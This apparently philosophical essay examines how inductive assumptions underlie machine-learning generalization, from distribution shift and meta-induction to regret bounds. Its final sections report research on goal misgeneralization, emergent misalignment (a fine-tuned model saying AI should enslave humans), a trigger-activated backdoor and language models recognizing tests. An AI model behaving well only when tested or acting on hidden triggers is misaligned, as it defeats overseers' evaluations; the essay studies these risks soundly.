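If the rates of positive tests among the ill and among the healthy haven't changed, we can correct for a change in how common the illness is without diagnosing anyone. When a share π of people are ill, the share who test positive is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), or 0.1 + 0.8π. If 14% test positive, π must be 5%, so about 32% of those who test positive are ill.

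Now suppose that the new population often carries a harmless infection that also triggers the test, so that specificity drops to 80%. With 5% ill, 23.5% of people test positive. The formula then gives a prevalence of about 17% and implies that 65% of positive results are right, when only 19% are. No one could detect the mistake from the test results alone, because a prevalence of 17% and an unchanged test would produce the same share of positives.

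Each correction therefore replaces the assumption that the whole distribution stays fixed with the assumption that one factor does. This narrower assumption is an improvement, since a doctor may know a good deal about whether a test works the same way in two populations, but it is still a uniformity assumption. Under concept shift, we can't use the old labels to predict the new ones unless we assume something about the change itself. Harman and Kulkarni's remark about slow change relies on the assumption that the *rate* of change will stay low.

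### Looking for what stays constant

In practice, it is often unclear which factor has changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images. Chance cannot explain the ImageNet drop, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of only 1.4 percentage points for the new set's 10,000 images.

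The models kept almost exactly the same order on the new images, and each point of improvement on the old set went with more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of reusing the same test images had led people to choose models that suited those images in particular. The researchers' preferred explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new images were slightly harder. If so, even a deliberate attempt to sample the same distribution again produced a different one. The old test set was still reliable for choosing between two models, but not for estimating their error rates on the new images.

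Can a learner discover from data what will stay constant? Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019, which they called invariant risk minimization. The training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or rivers. The learner chooses a function Φ that turns the measurements into features, and a rule w that predicts the label from those features. It minimizes

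the sum over environments e of R_e(w ∘ Φ)

where R_e is the risk in environment e, subject to the condition that w is the best rule for the features Φ in *every* environment at once. The condition rules out a feature whose relation to the label varies, because the best way of using it would vary too.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A model trained with empirical risk minimization relied on colour and predicted about 17% of the test labels correctly. A model trained with invariant risk minimization predicted about 67% correctly.

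The method succeeded because colour's reliability already differed between the two training environments. Had it been 85% in both, colour would have seemed constant and more reliable than shape. Inferring that what is constant in these environments will be constant in the next one is inductive, like inferring from past loaves of bread that the next loaf will nourish.

Results on more realistic data have been less encouraging. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed from seven image collections, each covering several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. When they tuned every method with equal care, none beat ordinary empirical risk minimization by more than about one percentage point on average. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*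 (2025) acknowledges that such benchmarks have challenged the promise that modelling causes would make AI generalize robustly. It tries to reconcile the apparent contradictions and argues for a more nuanced account of what causal knowledge contributes. The benchmark results suggest that constant relations are hard to find from a handful of environments, though they may still be useful to a learner who knows them.

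Causes matter most when people act on a prediction. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson imagine a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule can be accurate, but it would not predict what happens after the government introduces a laundry policy. Suppose, for example, that 20% of people smoke, that only smokers have stained clothes, and that 15% of smokers and 1% of other people develop lung cancer. The rule correctly predicts 15% for people with stained clothes and 1% for the rest, or 3.8% overall. Once everyone's clothes are clean, it predicts 1% for everybody, but the actual rate is still 3.8%.

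The policy changed the probability of cancer given clean clothes, so this is a concept shift, caused by the people using the rule. More data from before the policy would not have reduced the error, because the risk bound applies to the distribution that the policy replaced. Data from towns with different washing habits might have helped, since the link between stains and cancer would have varied from town to town. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson recommend inferring causal theories from the data and predicting from those. But causal inference needs an inductive bias of its own, since the proposed methods, they add, all favour theories with fewer causes. They also note that in some standard applications such methods reach the truth eventually, but no one can say in advance how large a sample will guarantee it.

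### A bound without probabilities

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, argue that the problem begins with talking about distributions at all. We can observe sample sizes and error rates, but nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are i.i.d. draws from a fixed unknown distribution. They also complain that people use "out-of-distribution" to explain opposite results. People call unfamiliar data out of distribution both when a model does badly on them, which they attribute to overfitting, and when it does well, which they attribute to "transfer learning".

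This complaint seems fair when people apply the label after seeing the result, but less so when they specify the shift beforehand. For example, the claim that prevalence has dropped to 5% while the test behaves as before implies that 32% of positive results will be right, which follow-up diagnoses could disprove.

Raginsky and Recht go further and say that i.i.d. claims cannot be empirically *tested* either, which is hard to reconcile with the zip code results. If the digits had been exchangeable, a capital of 4.71 × 10¹⁸ would have been almost impossible. Treating this as a refutation requires what Hallberg Szabadváry calls Cournot's principle, that we may be practically certain an event of very small probability will not happen. Anyone who accepts that principle can have strong evidence against exchangeability in data already seen, but has no corresponding way to confirm exchangeability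 for future data.

In place of a distribution, Raginsky and Recht compare two actual samples:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity of new data from old

They prove several inequalities of this form without any assumption about probability. One of them concerns rules that fit the old data exactly and are as small as possible, in the sense that the squares of their weights have the smallest sum. The error on the old data is then zero, and the dissimilarity term is a product:

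D² × (squared size of the rule fitting old and new data − squared size of the rule fitting old data)

For a single new case, D is the distance from its measurements to the nearest weighted combination of the old ones.

In a small example, the only old case has measurements (1, 0) and the value 1, so the smallest rule that fits it has weights (1, 0). A new case has measurements (0, 1) and an unknown value y. The rule predicts 0, so its squared error is y². The distance D is 1. The smallest rule that fits both cases has weights (1, y) and squared size 1 + y², while the old rule has squared size 1. The bound on the error is 1 × (1 + y² − 1), which is also y².

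Although the bound is as tight as possible, it doesn't help anyone who hasn't seen the new label, y. We can calculate D from the new measurements alone, but the other factor depends on y. To forecast y, we have to assume that a fairly small rule fits the old and new data together, which is a claim about the unobserved case.

So Hume's assumption is still there, restated as the claim that the dissimilarity is small. Raginsky and Recht write that any claim about new data needs "some inductive assumptions", and that theirs makes the similarity of future and past quantitative. The inequality follows from geometry, and an assumption about the world is needed only to conclude that the last term is small. The i.i.d. assumption is one such assumption. If the data are i.i.d. and a rule of limited size fits all of them, Raginsky and Recht recover a standard kind of guarantee, in which the bound on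 the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Someone who rejects the i.i.d. assumption can keep the inequality and argue for a small dissimilarity on other grounds.

### When new data are supposed to differ

For generative models, which produce text or images rather than labels, some researchers reject the i.i.d. assumption even as an ideal. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, accept that real uses of older systems often broke the assumption with only modest harm. For evaluating generative models they call it "broken beyond repair", for three main reasons:

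- We want to know how a model handles tasks unlike any it has met. Test cases drawn from the training distribution will often closely resemble training cases, so a good evaluation should deliberately avoid drawing them that way.
- A model's answers in a conversation depend on its earlier answers, so they are not independent.
- The space of possible texts is so vast that checking whether two distributions over it are the same is arguably meaningless.

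The first reason is the most important because it changes the goal. A model can raise its score on an i.i.d. test by memorizing answers to questions that are likely to recur. Sculley and colleagues instead want to know whether the model can solve a problem whose answer it could not have memorized.

They are especially worried about leakage, where a model's training data included the test material or something close to it. Every major language model they had tried could give detailed information about standard test sets from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Leakage undermines an evaluation even if the distribution never changes, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a rule chosen without using the test data. They propose using a steady supply of new tasks from competitions and treating any test as leaked once someone has put it online or sent it to a model. They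 work, or have worked, at Kaggle, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about leakage does not depend on it.

We still need an assumption about uniformity when the tasks are new. Competition organizers choose each task for being unlike anything before it. But if we expect a model to do as well on next year's tasks as it did on this year's, we are assuming that the new ones will be about as hard for it and unfamiliar in similar ways.

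## What justifies relying on learned behaviour

Anyone who deploys a learned system infers by induction that it will behave well in use because it behaved well in training and in tests. *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, distinguishes two inductions. The machine's induction is from the training cases to new cases, and its track record is the share of test cases that the model gets right. People make the other induction, from the places where they have tried such models to the next place, and its track record is the share of those places that turned out to resemble the test.

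Suppose a line sorts 94% of the test photographs correctly, and nine of the ten rivers where biologists have since installed cameras produced photographs like the test ones. The 94% measures how well the machine's induction has done, and the nine in ten measures how well the human induction, that new photographs will resemble the test ones, has done. Spelda and Stritecky's main claim is that the machine's figure holds beyond the test set only if the human induction also holds.

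Taken literally, the proposition is too strong. The medical test erred equally often on ill and healthy people, so its error rate stayed the same even when far fewer people were ill. But the proposition seems right about justification. Someone who expects 94% in an eleventh river needs a reason to think that the river resembles the test in whatever respects affect the errors. More test photographs from the old strait can't provide that reason, because the held-out test bound covers only new cases from the same distribution. Spelda and Stritecky argue that we also can't support the human induction by assuming that the data are i.i.d. or exchangeable, since that assumption is already a claim about unobserved cases.

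### Doing well with a given hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms without claiming to justify human induction. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. We can ask whether such an algorithm makes good use of the class it receives, though it makes no sense to ask whether it succeeds in general. A proof that it uses the class well is a model-relative justification.

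The same kind of proof covers the choice between whole algorithms. Suppose we have 10,000 labelled photographs and 1,000 algorithms. We train every algorithm on half of the photographs and keep the rule that makes the fewest errors on the other half. For m algorithms and n photographs, that rule's expected risk exceeds that of the best algorithm by at most √(ln m / n), which is about 2.6 percentage points here. As with empirical risk minimization, keeping the rule with the most errors instead would come equally close to the worst candidate.

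The proof assumes i.i.d. data and leaves the user to justify the candidates. A biologist who defends choosing straight lines by citing earlier surveys of the strait faces the same regress that arises for Sober's local assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the regress soon reaches assumptions that nobody arrived at by machine learning, at which point it becomes Hume's problem.

Deep learning makes this defence harder to apply, because its method and model are hard to separate. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, which the networks fitted perfectly. The class of rules that such a network can represent therefore excludes very little, so bounds based on the size of the class are useless. But the same networks do well on new pictures when the training labels are real. Much of their inductive bias must come from the network's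 design and the training procedure, which favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. Nobody wrote this bias down as an input, so it is hard to say which assumption a user should check.

### Local facts

In a draft chapter called *The Problem of Induction*, John Norton (2021) argues that it is a mistake to look for general rules of induction. On Norton's material theory, facts about the subject justify each inductive inference. For example, the conservation of energy justifies our confidence that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, so we don't need a general rule for extending past failures into the future. Norton takes Hume's problem to be a demand to justify a universal rule of induction, and concludes that the problem cannot arise without such rules.

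The obvious objection is that we know the licensing facts by induction too. John Worrall replied to Norton that the chain of support must reach a general claim at some point, and that we would then have to justify the step to that claim. Thomas Kelly argued that before anyone had any inductive knowledge, people would have had only particular observations, none general enough to license a first inference.

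Norton answers that scientists can start from a hypothesis they have no support for, as long as they find support later. Relations of support then form a tangled network rather than a chain. For example, when the physicist Hermann Helmholtz lectured on the conservation of energy in the winter of 1862–63, he drew on falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, each supported by its own experiments. After Einstein, evidence that mass is conserved also counted as evidence that energy is, and vice versa. Norton admits that such support is circular, but argues that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined.

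The theory describes well how a mature science earns trust, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. He could grant every link in the network and still ask why the whole should hold tomorrow, since the same experiments also fit a rival network in which energy is conserved only until midnight tonight. The theory does offer sensible advice to someone deciding whether to rely on a learned system, which is to find out *why* it scored well. For the seabass line, they can consult facts about fish and cameras, but people often know much less about what produced a large neural network's score.

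### The best method available

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives up on proving that induction is reliable. In his article *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), he rejects a priori proofs of reliability because they depend on how we spread probability over the possibilities. Suppose the oatmeal has been tasty on all ten mornings so far. If we treat every sequence of mornings as equally probable, the probability of a tasty bowl tomorrow is 1/2. If we treat every long-run frequency of tasty mornings as equally probable, it is 11/12. Schurz sees no objective reason to prefer either starting point.

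What Schurz defends is optimality: whatever the world is like, one strategy does at least as well in the long run as the best method available to us. The strategy is meta-induction. As Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, describes it, each of m methods predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1, and earns a score of 1 minus its error. After n rounds, the meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions, where each method's weight is

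exp(η × its total score so far), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

If there are two methods and they have scored 70 and 50 after 100 rounds, η is about 0.23 and the better one gets about 108 times the weight of the other. Spelda and Stritecky state the resulting guarantee as

best method's success rate − meta-inductivist's success rate ≤ 1.78 × √(ln m / n)

With 10 methods, the gap is at most about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. The proof doesn't assume that the data are i.i.d. or that they follow any probability distribution.

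The averaging is essential. Suppose someone instead copies whichever of two methods is ahead, and the copied method always errs while the other is right. The lead then keeps switching between them, so the copier is always wrong even though each method is right half the time.

Schurz then argues for ordinary induction. Methods that extend past patterns have so far predicted better than clairvoyants and guesswork, so meta-induction gives them more weight. Schurz says this is not circular, because the case for meta-induction was mathematical. That seems right, but the argument justifies a policy of weighting methods by their record without showing that the leading method will do well on the next case.

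Spelda and Stritecky think the most anyone can claim for human induction is that it is optimal, and they recommend public records of which models succeeded where. This approach has three serious limits.

- *All the methods may be poor.* If the best of ten methods is right 55% of the time, the bound after 1,000 rounds guarantees only 46.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Schurz agrees that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent methods to draw on.
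- *The weights depend on feedback.* Astronomers who use a model to reconstruct an image of a distant object can't go there to check it, and nobody can revisit the climates of the deep past. Spelda and Stritecky note that even a delay in the feedback increases the losses in the meantime.
- *One error may be irreversible.* A system that avoids disaster with probability 99.9% in each round has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

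Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, on the assumption that any mistake is recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent can find out which of two actions is ruinous only by taking one of them. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, and prove that in general it must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, there is an algorithm whose rate of asking and regret both approach zero. The justification therefore again depends partly on a suitable hypothesis class.

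Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that meta-induction is just another learning algorithm. It errs as often as any other when averaged over all possible sequences. Wolpert accepts that regret bounds are true, but says they concern how methods compare head to head, which the no-free-lunch theorems leave open.

The oatmeal example shows how both can hold. One method forecasts halfway between "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday", and a forecast of one half counts as half an error. Like every other method, it averages 1.5 errors in three days over the eight possible histories. But it never finishes more than one error behind the better of those two methods, whereas each of them sometimes finishes two errors behind the other.

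Wolpert argues that on the usual Bayesian view of decisions, such comparisons give no reason to prefer a method. Schurz replies that averaging over all sequences amounts to treating them as equally probable, and that this assigns probability zero to every infinite sequence in which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. Wolpert also has a version that averages over probability distributions, but Schurz shows that it makes the same assumption about those distributions. Schurz's position seems stronger, for the reason Sterkenburg and Grünwald gave against equal weighting. Still, a regret bound gives no reason to expect success, and it is a reason to use meta-induction only for someone who cares about not falling far behind the best method.

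### Several rules that fit the same record

A system's good record may also leave open what it has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agents were rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore fitted every training level equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

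In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found a more surprising case, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class, even though the code in the answers was the same.

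The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, roughly "be harmful". In a 2026 follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues examined why models learn the broad rule. They showed that a model can learn just the narrow task if the training also penalizes changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training tends towards the broad rule, which fits the data more efficiently and is more stable when the researchers disturb the model. People discovered this inductive bias by experiment, after the models already had it, and the paper reports that experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

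Hume left open in which respects new cases must resemble old ones, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) follows Goodman in holding that induction cannot certify any choice of these respects. The problem also arises without invented words like Goodman's "grue". In CoinRun, when the coin was always at the end of the level, running to the end worked as well as going to the coin. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere was enough to favour the intended rule, but somebody first had to think of moving the coin.

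### Systems that can recognize a test

Tests always differ from real use in some ways, and most of these differences do not affect what a system does. But a system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether it has learned to behave well or only to behave well when tested, because the two behaviours are identical on every test. Choosing between green and grue poses much the same problem, since Goodman's definition of grue also treats the emeralds that people have examined differently from the rest.

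There is good evidence that language models can often recognize tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. This doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognize a test. But Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can depend on a cue in the request. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared. About half of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent, so anyone testing the model without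 the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

This is a problem of distribution shift, since tests and real use are different distributions, but a similar problem can arise for a learner whose guarantee involves no distribution. One such learner starts with many candidate rules and gives them weights that add up to 1. It predicts whatever the rules with most of the remaining weight predict, and discards each rule after its first error. Each time the learner is wrong, it discards rules that hold at least half of the remaining weight. If one rule is always right and started with a weight of 1/1,024, the learner can therefore make at most ten mistakes, whatever order the cases come in and wherever they come from.

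This bound limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen. A rule that is right on every low-stakes case loses no weight, and it may still be wrong on the first case where an error would be disastrous. To rule that out, we would need a reason to believe that the learned behaviour does not depend on the stakes, and a record of low-stakes cases cannot provide one.
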